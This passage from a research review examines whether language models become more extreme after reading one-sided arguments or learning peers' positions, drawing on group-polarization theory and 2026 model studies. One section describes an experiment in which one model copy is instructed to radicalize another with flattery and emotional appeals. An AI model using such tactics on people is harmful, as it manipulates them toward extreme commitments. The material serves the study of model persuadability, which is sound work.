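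On some issues, one-sided arguments did not change how often models chose a side, often because there was little room for change. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments. Arguments for that side could hardly raise the figure, though they might have shifted answers on a graded scale.

A few arguments seemed to backfire. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more likely to support a TikTok ban after reading arguments against one. This was the largest reversal, and most others were tiny. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 13 reversals averaging 1.1%, or about one answer in 90. With hundreds of comparisons, some reversals of that size would occur by chance. Cisneros-Velarde used supporting arguments on different questions and never found an increase in negative answers.

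Claude Opus 4's 26 reversals had a different cause. Without arguments, it often refused to take a side, including in 83.3% of its answers on gun control. Adding any arguments, even a balanced set, stopped the refusals. Its shares for and against then changed because it had started answering, so persuasion may have played no part. Without the balanced setting, an experimenter could easily have attributed the change to one-sided input.

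Triedman and Shmatikov's main score, open-mindedness, counts a change only if the model's most common answer flips. Like Cisneros-Velarde's majority count, it doesn't register when a model chooses the same side more often than before. Even a rise in the raw share of answers for that side would show only that the model had become more consistent, since it might still favour that side just as mildly.

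In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 210 disputed questions, using systems that look up documents before answering. When they added accurate documents that all took one side, the answers leaned toward that side, and leaned further as the share of such documents grew. The researchers then had software select two documents for, two against and one neutral, and told the model to avoid bias. Together, these changes moved the average score 0.106 to 0.350 points closer to zero on a scale from −1 (every answer against) to +1 (every answer for), depending on the direction and number of added documents.

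This is good evidence that accurate text can move a model solely through the choice of what to include. It doesn't show that the answers became more extreme, because each was counted only as for, neutral or against. It also doesn't show that the balanced result was the right one, since the evidence might not be evenly divided on all 210 questions.

### Reinforcing what the model already says

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing same-side input. The researchers had two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, talk to each other. One copy, the target, played one of 3,309 personas, each based on one respondent's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The other copy, the influencer, first talked to the target to find a belief that was important to the target, such as "Retirement enhances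 quality of life." The target also picked the belief least important to it from a list of ten, which included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches."

The conversation lasted 30 turns. The influencer tried to make the target more extreme about the important belief in one condition and about the unimportant belief in another. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the target answered questions about how important the belief was, how warmly it felt toward the belief's supporters and opponents, and how much money and time it would give. It also said whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, or go to war, for the belief. These answers were not added to the conversation, so they could not influence later turns.

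To compare the two conditions, Seckin and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta_i = (R_i^U - R_i^C) - (P_i^U - P_i^C)$$

for each measure $i$. $R$ stands for reinforcing the important belief and $P$ for promoting the unimportant one. $U$ marks the conversations in which the influencer pushed with no prescribed tactic, and $C$ the neutral controls. A positive result means that pushing had more effect on the belief the target already held dear. The result was positive on all six measures, and the difference widened during the conversation. Most of the rise under reinforcement came early, after which several measures levelled off or fell back.

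The researchers also tried tactics such as flattery, emotional appeals and criticism of the other side. All had more effect than neutral discussion, but none was the most effective on every measure.

A model might raise its ratings simply because it is asked the same questions repeatedly. To check for this, Seckin and colleagues asked the target about two other beliefs while the influencer tried to change the important one. Ratings rose for the related belief but stayed comparatively low and stable for the unimportant one, so the target was not raising its answers indiscriminately.

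The larger effect may not have come from reinforcement itself. The important beliefs were about things like family finances, work and health, while the unimportant ones were about things like whether violets are more appealing than roses. Anyone would find it easier to become passionate about the first kind. A fairer comparison would use the same belief for everyone and vary whether the target already held it.

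The measures also concern how devoted someone is to a belief, not how extreme the belief is. A person can come to care deeply about a small charge on carrier bags without wanting a total ban. The influencer's instructions to push included extreme answers to several of the same questions, such as the warmest possible feeling toward supporters and the coldest toward opponents. A target that moved toward those ratings was converging on its partner and could not overshoot on that measure.

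The results therefore show only that a small model playing a person becomes more committed to a belief when a determined partner encourages it, and more so for beliefs it cared about at the start. The main comparison also held for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another developer. It is not known whether it holds for a large assistant that answers as itself after reading arguments from someone with no instructions to radicalize it.

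### Graded scales and moderate sources

Other 2026 studies leave the same gap. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (January 2026) tested persuasion on six models using only yes-or-no questions and left graded scales to later research. Where researchers have used finer scales, the results do not point to steady escalation. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested seven models with increasingly strong left-wing economic framing. Five of the seven, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, moved less on the economic scale under the most extreme framing than under the moderate one, so the more extreme framing left a wider gap between its position and theirs.

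Conversations between models give similar results. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and tracked their stances on a five-point scale. Without assigned sides, the models settled at stances of their own and did not grow steadily more extreme. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that larger groups that start neutral also converge, but *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) describes groups that drift toward extremist members.

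The most direct evidence that models exaggerate comes from a different kind of task. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a short argument about a statement, such as "We should increase fuel tax", from one of five assigned stances ranging from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". The same model then read the argument in a fresh context and identified the stance it expressed. Liu and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 statements, with nine models.

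The models often turned mild stances into strong ones. GPT-5.4 recovered "Agree" only 14.7% of the time and "Disagree" 13.6% of the time. It exaggerated a mild stance into the strong one on the same side in about 82% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate of the nine models, at about 30%. The reverse error, turning a strong stance into a mild one, was less common in all nine models and happened only about 0.5% of the time with GPT-5.4. If the models were merely bad at judging intensity, the two errors should have been about equally common. Telling GPT-5.4 to check its work and giving it more time to reason cut its exaggeration rate to about 30%.

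The exaggeration could come from how the model writes arguments or how it reads them. To find out which, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the statement "The use of AI should be abandoned". GPT-5.4 consistently read the arguments it had written from the "Disagree" stance as strong disagreement, but none of them struck a majority of the human readers that way. On this statement, then, the model exaggerated when reading. The statement may be unusual, however, because the human readers took all 20 arguments written from the "Agree" stance as disagreement.

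Liu and colleagues did not ask for the models' own views, so this is not overshoot as defined earlier, but it suggests how overshoot could arise. Suppose an article's position is +1 and a model reads it as +3. If the model starts at 0 and moves most of the way toward that reading, it may end up at +2, past the article's actual position. An experimenter who used the same model to rate the article would miss this overshoot, because +2 is short of the model's rating of +3. Human ratings of the article would reveal the misreading.

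## The accumulation of one-sided arguments

If a model's support for a plastics ban rises from 65 to 85 after it reads ten arguments for the ban, the simplest explanation is that the arguments persuaded it. Persuasive arguments theory explains group polarization in the same way, and its predictions are specific enough to test on a model. The theory explains why a stance becomes more extreme, but leaves open whether it can become more extreme than the stance of the people who supplied the arguments. That depends on how the reader combines the arguments.

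### A pool of arguments

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, developed the theory in a series of papers in the 1970s. They assumed that a culture has a pool of arguments about any disputed question. Each person knows some of these arguments and leans toward the side for which they know more and better ones. When people discuss the question, they share arguments that others don't know. How far a listener's view then moves depends on the arguments' direction, validity (whether the listener accepts them as sound) and novelty (whether the listener had already thought of them).

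Two groups with identical opinions can shift by different amounts in a discussion, depending on how many of the arguments are new to their members. Suppose three people each know two arguments for the ban and one against it, so all three mildly favour it. If they all know the same three arguments, nobody hears a new one, and the theory predicts no shift. But if they know the same argument against the ban and each knows two different arguments for it, the discussion leaves everyone with six arguments for and one against. Stasser and Titus (1985), who studied how groups pool information, call information "shared" if every member has it beforehand and "unshared" if only one member does. According to the theory, the unshared arguments cause the second group's shift toward the ban.

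Nobody in this example has to reason badly. *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti, 2016) describes a similar case in which two people each know a different argument against something. After talking, they both know both arguments, so each has reason to oppose it more firmly. If a third person joins with an argument in favour, the debate comes closer to a tie.

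*Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) turned the theory into a computer simulation. Each simulated person's opinion is the average of the arguments they have in mind, with +1 for each argument in favour and −1 for each argument against. By that rule, the three people above go from (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33 to (6 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.71. In one run, 100 simulated people all started at 0, each with five arguments for and five against from a pool of 30 on each side. They talked almost exclusively to people with the same opinion as themselves, and each time they picked up a new argument, they forgot an old one. After about 30,000 conversations, nearly everyone had reached −1 or +1, in two camps of about the same size, even though the model included no drive to differ from others.

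Whether the group split depended on how strongly people preferred like-minded partners, which Mäs and Flache varied in another set of runs with 20 simulated people. When the preference was weak or absent, every run ended in consensus, because people kept hearing arguments from the other side. A language model that reads ten arguments for a ban and none against it is like someone who never meets anyone from the other side.

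### New arguments and opposing arguments

Proietti describes how psychologists usually tested the theory. Participants consider a choice between a safe option and a risky one, say how inclined they are to switch to the risky one, and write down arguments for and against switching. The experimenters pass the arguments around, the participants rate them for persuasiveness and novelty, and everyone answers the original question again. Polarization occurred only when people exchanged arguments, but talking face to face did not increase it. That makes the theory easier to apply to a language model, which receives arguments as text.

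Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) tested novelty directly in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, using arguments that people had given in response to the choice dilemmas. In the first of two studies, people found arguments more persuasive when they were both valid and novel than when they were valid but obvious, or novel but invalid. In the second, people read sets of valid arguments, and their attitudes moved in the direction of the novel arguments rather than the familiar ones. The second result is more useful because it concerns changes in people's attitudes rather than their opinions of the arguments.

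In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, published the same year, Vinokur and Burnstein tested a case where their theory and social comparison theory predict opposite results: groups split into two camps of similar size. Social comparison theory predicts that discussion will widen the gap between the camps, because people mainly want to stand out in the direction their own side values. Vinokur and Burnstein's theory predicts that the gap will narrow, because each camp hears arguments it had not considered. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the gap narrowed greatly. The usual group polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The gap narrowed less on popular topics, which fits their theory because people have probably already heard both sides. However, people may also hold firmer opinions on such topics, which could explain the same result.

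A year earlier, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur had maintained that arguments alone adequately explain polarization. They were replying to Sanders and Baron, who thought that comparison with others motivates the shift and that arguments make it easier.

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that new information drives polarization. In *Silent minority*, by Prahl, Van Swol and Kolb, participants read three favourable and six unfavourable pieces of information about Donald Trump and then joined an online chat in which the majority disliked him. The others in the chat, who worked for the experimenters, brought up either new information or information the participant had just read. The results did not support the idea, and Brauer (1995) found that repeating familiar arguments can polarize a group too. Novelty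 is therefore a good hypothesis about why models polarize, although it is not settled as an explanation for people.

### Averaging and adding

Suppose a reader's stance on the ban is +1 on the scale from −3 to +3, and the reader meets five arguments that each point to +2. One way to combine them is a weighted average. With $s_0$ for the starting stance, $a_i$ for the position that argument $i$ points to, and $w$ for the weights, the new stance is

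$$s = \frac{w_0 s_0 + \sum_i w_i a_i}{w_0 + \sum_i w_i}$$

If the starting stance has a weight of 2 and each argument a weight of 1, five arguments bring the reader to (2 × 1 + 5 × 2)/7 ≈ 1.7. Ten such arguments give 1.83 and a hundred give 1.98. More arguments move the reader closer to +2 but never past it.

Many mathematical models of social influence assume that people average one another's opinions. Mäs and Flache point out that nobody in such a model can move outside the group's initial range of opinions. In their own model, simulated people could move outside that range because they averaged arguments, each of which sat at one end of the scale. A language model could overshoot in the same way. An article may reach a moderate conclusion of +1 from arguments that would each point to +3 if read alone. A language model that averages in the article's conclusion will stop short of +1, but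 one that averages in each argument separately may end up near +3. To detect this, experimenters need people to rate the separate arguments as well as the whole article.

The other way to combine arguments is to add them up. This is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds, and each independent argument adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio $L_i$:

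$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \log \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \sum_i \log L_i$$

In the beach-litter example, the reader starts at 0.60 and each argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose the author of the arguments is 70% sure of the claim. A reader who averages the author's confidence with their own will never go above 0.70, but one who adds each argument's log-likelihood ratio to their log-odds passes 0.70 with the second argument and is above 0.999 after twenty. Because log-odds have no upper limit, enough arguments can bring this second reader arbitrarily close to certainty, however unsure the author was.

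A reader who adds up every argument on an advocate's list at full strength ends up with a more extreme position than is warranted. This error is called selection neglect, because the reader ignores that the arguments were chosen to favor one side. A reader who averages the arguments may happen to land closer to the warranted position.

Log-odds measure confidence, so adding them can move a model's rating from +1 to +3 only if the rating rises with the model's confidence. This seems likely on scales that measure strength of agreement, since "strongly agree" can mean either that the speaker is very sure or that the speaker wants a great deal.

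Weak arguments can show whether a reader averages or adds. Suppose a reader starts at 0, again with a weight of 2, and reads two arguments worth +3 each. Averaging gives 6/4 = 1.5. If the reader also sees two weak arguments worth +1 each, the average falls to 8/6 ≈ 1.33, so the extra support makes the reader less favourable. A reader who adds becomes more favourable with any extra support, however weak. An experimenter could run this comparison on a language model without knowing the warranted stance.

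### What would follow for a model

If language models respond to arguments as the theory says people do, four things should happen. The content of the arguments should matter, so an equally long list about another topic should have no effect. A longer list should move the model further than a shorter one. Arguments new to the model should move it more than familiar ones. A balanced list should roughly cancel the shift, as long as the two sides' arguments are about equally strong.

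Some results from the previous section already bear on the balance and number of arguments. Mixed lists softened Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about historic statues, which is consistent with the theory, as is Yang and colleagues' finding on the share of one-sided documents. Llama 3.1 405B's swing on the Affordable Care Act fits neither averaging nor adding, unless the one argument in favour carried far more weight than the others.

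Novelty is harder to test because an experimenter first has to decide what counts as new for a model. One criterion is whether the model produces the argument when asked. An experimenter could ask the model fifty times for the main arguments on both sides of the plastics question and have people match the arguments across lists. An argument that appears in 45 lists would count as familiar, and one that never appears would count as new for practical purposes, even if the pretraining data contained it many times.

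(One could also measure how improbable the model finds the text of each argument. However, odd wording can make a familiar argument improbable, and a new one may consist of quite predictable sentences.)

Once the arguments are sorted this way, the second of the 1978 studies is easy to repeat. People would first check that four familiar arguments against the ban and four new ones for it are equally valid, and the model would then read all eight. If novelty matters, the model should move toward supporting the ban. A further condition could test whether familiar arguments act as reminders by having the model write its own list of arguments for both sides before reading the familiar ones. If the familiar arguments still moved the model as much as they did without the list, they probably weren't acting as reminders.

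Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but Cisneros-Velarde's results hint at how it might turn out. He built his set of arguments from a preliminary list supplied by GPT-5, so many of them are arguments a language model produces when asked. They still changed models' answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, which comes from the same developer as GPT-5, was among the models that moved most. Some of the arguments may have been new to the smaller models, but an argument probably doesn't have to be new to have an effect.

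### Replacing the arguments

The 132 arguments in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment are plain sentences without rhetoric. One of the 30 questions is whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Catholic and Orthodox churches, was a good religious event. One argument in favour is that it allowed distinct Christian traditions to develop. To test whether the arguments' content mattered, Cisneros-Velarde paired each question with arguments from another question, either in the same topic class (historical, political or religious) or in a different one.

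The table shows the results for yes-or-no questions with the arguments in a single paragraph. The first column of figures is the number of questions, out of 30, to which the model mostly answered yes when given no arguments. The other columns show how that number changed.

| Model | No arguments | Question's own arguments | Arguments from the same class | Arguments from another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
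| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | +14 | +2 | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | +10 | −1 | −1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | +7 | −4 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 | +6 | 0 | −5 |

With the wrong arguments, the effect almost disappeared or reversed. So the models were not just agreeing with whatever followed a list of confident statements.

The agree-or-disagree version gave a similar result for three of the models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, agreed on 13 more questions after reading the original arguments in a paragraph, but on no more after reading other arguments from the same class. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the published figures for same-class arguments are identical to those for the original arguments, including the number of neutral answers. If the figures are correct, irrelevant arguments from the same class worked just as well on these two models, but such an exact match could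 also be a copying error. Arguments from other classes had much less effect on both models.

Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the effect comes from the content of the arguments and not from sycophancy. The role of content is well supported, but the evidence doesn't rule out sycophancy. A user who lists three benefits of the Great Schism gives the model reasons to approve of it and also reveals which answer they probably want. Replacing the list with one about another topic removes both the reasons and the hint. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to keep the arguments and change what the prompt indicates about the user's opinion.

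A model could also take the question as asking whether the conclusion follows from the arguments, because it comes straight after them and begins with "Then", as in "Then, was the Great Schism a good religious event?" A yes would then mean that the arguments support the conclusion, which is true of relevant arguments and false of irrelevant ones. This would also explain why Llama 3.1 8B said yes less often after irrelevant arguments than after no arguments at all. The published example of the yes-or-no prompt even states the conclusion as a fact just before asking about it. Asking in a separate message, without "then", would measure the model's stance better.

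### Removing the relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result with long texts. For three conservative texts, three progressive texts and ten of their political questions, they used software to rank every sentence by how close its meaning was to the topic of each question. They then replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with a redaction notice. If a book changes a model's answer about plastics through its sentences about plastics, replacing those sentences should remove most of the change.

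Grok 4 switched 90.0% of its answers after reading the conservative texts, whether or not the 200 closest sentences were removed. Removing them had no consistent effect on DeepSeek V3.1, whose switches fell from 16.7% to 6.7% for conservative texts and rose from 10.0% to 27.8% for progressive ones. Each figure is based on only three texts and ten questions, so a single changed answer shifts it by about 3 points, and most of these differences could be noise.

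Geng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the broad framing of a text causes the shift and that specific information on the topic matters less. But in the other half of the test, they gave the models only the most relevant sentences. Grok 4 switched 76.7% of its answers after reading 10 conservative sentences and 90.0% after reading 50, the same share as after the complete texts. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book was therefore enough to shift the answers.

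The most likely reason is that the books repeat the same points many times. At 20 words per sentence, an 80,000-word text has about 4,000 sentences, so 200 sentences are only 5% of it. Software that ranks sentences by topic will also miss some of the arguments that matter. A passage arguing that governments should leave businesses alone gives a reason to oppose a plastics ban, even if it never mentions plastic. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly picks up similarity of meaning and could miss other kinds of relevance.

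Grok 4's 90% is also far above its 27.2% average over all the reading experiments, so its answers must have changed unusually easily on these six texts and ten questions. There was no comparison with an unrelated book, such as a cookbook, so it is impossible to say how many answers would have changed after any long text.

The two results are fairly consistent, because the experiments removed different amounts of relevant material. Cisneros-Velarde removed all of it, since an argument about some other historical event has no bearing on the Great Schism. Geng and colleagues removed only a small part and left the general principles in place.

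The questions also differ in how easy they are to guess from someone's other opinions. People who oppose gun control and high taxes often also oppose plastics bans, so a reader of a conservative book can guess what its author would probably think about plastics, even if the book never mentions them. Knowing someone's view of one historical event doesn't help much in guessing their view of the Great Schism. If Grok 4 picked up the general outlook of the books and answered accordingly, that would be an effect of one-sided input, but not persuasion by argument.

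An experimenter could separate the two by giving a model ten arguments from one political side, none of them about the environment or about regulation in general, and then asking about the plastics ban. Persuasive arguments theory predicts no change, because none of the ten is a reason for or against a ban. If the answer changed anyway, the model would be inferring a position on the ban from the political outlook behind the arguments.

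### The number of arguments

Cisneros-Velarde found no clear trend in whether more arguments move a model further. In one version of the experiment, the prompt made it look as if the model had already said yes to each argument. In that version, Llama 3.3 70B changed to yes on 3 of the 10 questions with three arguments, 3 of the 7 with four, 3 of the 7 with five, 1 of the 3 with six and 1 of the 3 with seven.

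This is a weak test. Each question had a fixed number of arguments, so comparing three arguments with seven also means comparing different questions. Only six questions had more than five arguments. It would be better to ask the same question with three, five and then seven arguments from the same list.

Yes-or-no answers could also hide a steady effect, and a formula for how evidence builds up in a model's context shows how. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled the context of Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 short exchanges. In each one, a user asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say, and the assistant answered as a person with a particular trait would, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers then measured the probability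 $p$ that the model's next answer would also fit the trait. They describe it with

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

Here $N$ is the number of exchanges in the context, $b$ is the model's starting log-odds and $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence. The exponent contains a discount, $\alpha$. The larger $\alpha$ is, the less each further exchange adds. If it were 0, every exchange would count equally, as in Bayes' rule for independent evidence. The last term represents activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector of strength $m$ to the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Steering towards the trait has the same effect as raising $b$, so the model needs fewer exchanges to reach the same probability.

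Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and there is no steering. The probability of an answer that fits the trait starts at 2%. It reaches 12% after 4 exchanges, 50% after 16, 88% after 36 and 98% after 64. In general, the halfway point comes at

$$N^* = \left( -\frac{a m + b}{\gamma} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

which in this example is 4² = 16.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to part of their data and used it to predict the rest. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five traits, and the correlation for the halfway points was 0.97. The held-out data came from different steering strengths, so the close fit is better evidence for how the formula handles new steering strengths than for how it handles contexts longer than the ones they tried. The main results come from one small model, and the researchers also tested two others of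 similar size.

With the invented values from the example, three arguments would add √3 ≈ 1.7 to the log-odds and seven would add √7 ≈ 2.6. When the randomness in its answers is turned off, as in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, a model answers yes whenever its log-odds are above zero. Going from three arguments to seven would therefore change the answer only if the model started between −2.6 and −1.7. A model that started at −1 would already answer yes after three, and one that started at −5 would still answer no after seven. Few of the 30 questions are likely to start in that narrow range, so every argument could have raised the log-odds without producing a visible trend in the answers, and the missing trend is not evidence for or against accumulation.

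The formula is a version of the adding rule, with a discount for later evidence. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, the log-odds keep rising without limit. If arguments about a plastics ban built up this way, a long enough list could move a model to a more extreme position than that of the person who wrote it. But two features of the experiment make it risky to apply the result to arguments.

First, the exchanges in the context were examples of someone's behaviour and contained no arguments. After 64 answers in the manner of a psychopath, a model can reasonably predict a 65th without being persuaded that the psychopath is right.

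Second, every exchange fitted the trait, so the model was moving toward a source at 100%, which is convergence in the terms used here. A reader who averaged the exchanges would also move toward 100% without passing it. If the reader starts near 0 and gives that start a weight of $w$, averaging in $N$ exchanges at 100% gives about $N/(w+N)$.

A moderately one-sided source would distinguish the two rules. Suppose only 70% of the exchanges in the context fit the trait. A model that averages should level off at about 70%. Under the formula's logic, each exchange that fits counts for the trait and each one that doesn't counts against it. Because most of them fit, the evidence keeps growing, and the model should pass 70% and approach certainty. The equivalent test with arguments would use a long list by an author who says they favour the ban only mildly, and have the model answer on a graded scale.

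## Comparison with other people's positions

A reader who sees ten arguments for a plastics ban also learns that somebody supports the ban. In persuasive arguments theory, that knowledge has no effect, because only the arguments change people's positions. Social comparison theory holds that people also change their positions when they learn where others stand, even if they hear no reasons.

### Standing at least as far as one's peers

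The theory takes its name from a 1954 paper by the psychologist Leon Festinger. *Social Comparison and Influence in Groups* (Forsyth, 2000) traces its roots to earlier research on how group members come to agree. Festinger thought that people judge their opinions by comparing them with other people's when they can't check them directly. A driver can check whether a street is a dead end by going to look, but nobody can check an opinion about a plastics ban that way.

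On its own, comparison with other people's positions explains agreement better than polarization. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved, although it was still. Alone, most people settled on a personal average between 1 and 10 inches. In groups of two or three, high and low estimates converged near the middle. Festinger thought people want to be a little better than others in their abilities, but he saw hardly any such upward push in their opinions.

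Roger Brown used comparison with others to explain the risky shift in his 1965 textbook *Social Psychology*. People admire boldness in some situations, and most assume they are at least as bold as average. Discussion shows many of them that they are not, so they become bolder. Where people admire caution, the same process makes them more cautious. Sanders and Baron were still defending the importance of comparison in 1977.

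Hale (1984) writes in *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* that the versions of the theory share Brown's assumptions and that, in all of them, seeing other people's choices is enough to cause a shift.

Wanting to be at least average differs from conformity, which pulls people toward the group's average from both sides. If $s$ is a person's stance, $m$ the group's average and $k$ a number between 0 and 1, conformity gives the new stance

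$$s' = s + k(m - s)$$

A person who wants to be at least a margin $d$ ahead of the average instead moves to

$$s' = \max(s,\, m + d)$$

Suppose four people rate the ban at 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5. If they conform completely, all four end up at 1.5 and the average stays the same. If each only wants to be at least average ($d = 0$), the two lowest move up to 1.5 and the others stay put, so the average rises to 2, although nobody has passed the most extreme member.

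The theory can produce overshoot of the source, but only if $d$ is above zero, meaning that people want to move past their peers and not just match them. For example, four people who all start at +1 and want to be half a point ahead would go to +1.5, then to +2, and on to the end of the scale.

### Positions without arguments

The obvious test is to show people only other people's choices. Hale's review covers many such experiments, most of which used the dilemmas from the risky-shift research. Four studies found no statistically significant shift when people answered, saw the others' answers and then answered again. Other studies found a shift, but only about half as large as the one after a discussion.

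A possible reason is that people don't like to change an answer they have just given in front of others. David Myers and his colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for the two stages. One group answered the dilemmas alone. A second group saw the distribution of those answers before answering themselves, and they made more extreme choices. According to Hale, such experiments produced shifts about as large as those after discussion.

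In a 1977 experiment, Myers added a third group, which saw the second group's answers. The third group was more extreme than the first but no more extreme than the second. So the shift did not keep growing, as it would if people always wanted to be a fixed distance ahead of others. This may be because people also have an ideal answer in mind and don't want to go beyond it. When researchers asked people for their own choice, the average person's choice and the ideal choice, their own choice usually fell between the other two. But this happened only when people gave their own choice first, so the question order may have produced some of the pattern.

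Even a clear shift after people see only others' positions doesn't prove that they want to look good. Forsyth describes Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's 1955 distinction between normative influence, where people want to meet others' expectations, and informational influence, where they treat others' answers as evidence. Glaeser and Sunstein showed by calculation that when several people have separately come to favour a ban mildly, a rational reader can have reason to favour it more strongly than any of them. Seeing a peer's answer may also prompt people to think of arguments for it, so persuasive arguments could still help explain the shift.

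Hale's own experiments suggest that the effect depends on how clear the situation is. In the first, people saw others' choices without any discussion. When the dilemma was ambiguous, those choices influenced them more and the content of the dilemma influenced them less. In the second, groups discussed the dilemmas, and their decisions shifted only when the dilemmas were clear. Hale concludes that both theories are right, and that comparison matters more in ambiguous cases while arguments matter more in clear ones.

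Daniel Isenberg reached a similar compromise in a 1986 meta-analysis of the published experiments. He found that both processes contributed to polarization, with an average effect, expressed as a correlation, of about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. These averages depend on how strong each experiment made its arguments or comparisons, and a page of good arguments is a stronger treatment than a row of numbers showing other people's positions. The gap therefore doesn't show that arguments matter nearly twice as much in an ordinary discussion.

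The theory has another weakness, which matters for simulations. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* points out that both theories predict polarization in every like-minded group, whatever its members' starting positions. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) adds that neither theory explains how its process competes with the pressure to reach a consensus. So if a group fails to polarize, it is hard to tell whether comparison was absent or was outweighed by the pull toward the middle.

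### What a language model would need

Social comparison could push a model toward an extreme only if the model had a peer group, a direction that the group valued, something that worked like a motive to look good, and a mistaken idea of where its peers stood.

A prompt can easily supply a peer group by describing other people or other models and stating their answers. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), human experts influenced models' answers more than other language models did. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models were also influenced by whether the peers belonged to their own group, but less than by the peers' credentials.

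A model could also learn from its training which direction is valued. Text written by people shows which positions they admire, and preference training rewards some positions over others. An experimenter could measure this by asking a model for its own answer, the average person's answer and the most admirable answer. The order of the questions affected the results with people, but it could not affect a model's answers if each question were asked in a separate conversation.

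The motive is harder to establish. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tested for it by comparing public votes, in which the ballot carried the voter's name, with votes that weren't public. The researchers gave a model a preference for one option, told it that several other people preferred the opposite option, and had it vote 120 times in each condition. If a model goes along with the others more often when its name is on the ballot, information can't explain the extra votes, because the others' opinions are the same in both conditions.

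The study concludes that its models conform for both normative and informational reasons, although Llama 3.1 8B did not conform in either kind of test. This is reasonable evidence that a model's answers can depend on who will see them. It doesn't show a wish to take a more extreme position than others, because a vote for one of two options can match the peers' position but can't go beyond it.

### Models that see only their peers' answers

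In several experiments, models saw others' answers but not the reasons for them. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* added a line to each question giving the number of friends, experts or other language models who had answered yes or no. Each group had one, three, five or nine members, who all gave the same answer. That answer was equally likely to be right or wrong, so following it would not have improved a model's answers on average.

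*LLMs Trust Their Own* showed models a unanimous wrong majority and counted how often they gave up an answer they had got right on their own. Models with at least 27 billion weights mostly resisted, and their rate exceeded 20% in only two of 36 combinations of model and task. The fourteen combinations with the most conformity also tended to be harder, with the models answering a median of 48.5% of the questions correctly alone, compared with 69.0% in the other combinations. This resembles Hale's finding that other people's choices matter more in ambiguous cases. If this pattern extends to disputed questions, which have no answer to check, models may be easier to influence on them than these results suggest.

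*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that models that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally, so a model may give in without losing track of its original view. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites research by Qu and colleagues in which a wrong consensus led to harmful changes more readily than a correct one led to helpful changes.

All of these test conformity. The peers usually disagree with the model, and the answers aren't graded, so a model can join its peers but can't go further than they do. To test social comparison, an experimenter would need peers on the model's own side and a graded scale. Suppose a model's baseline stance on the ban is +1 and the experimenter tells it that five peers also rated the ban +1. Conformity should leave its rating at +1, but social comparison should push it above its peers' rating, and further if they will see its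 answer.

A model that treats the peers' ratings as evidence might also move higher, but only if the peers formed their opinions separately. If the prompt says that four of them copied the fifth, that reason for moving higher mostly disappears, but a tendency to outdo the peers should remain.

### Four agents and a compromise

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tested a group of four agents, each a copy of a language model playing one participant, with a procedure adapted from Moscovici and Zavalloni's. The agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed a question until they agreed, and then rated it individually. The study measured the change in their average rating.

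The researchers used a method they call RePair, which runs the same simulation with and without one extra sentence in every agent's profile. They compared five such sentences across 24 combinations of model and prompt wordings, eight for each of three models. Each sentence had five alternative wordings.

Without an extra sentence, the average rating changed by −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across configurations, which is too small to distinguish from no change. In 21 of the 24 runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, as expected if the agents had compromised. The table shows how much each extra sentence added to the change in the average rating, and the number of speaking turns per run.

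| Extra sentence | Effect on the average | Speaking turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5 |
| Would rather not hold the group up (conformity) | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| Agrees more easily with new arguments | +0.19 | 2.3 |
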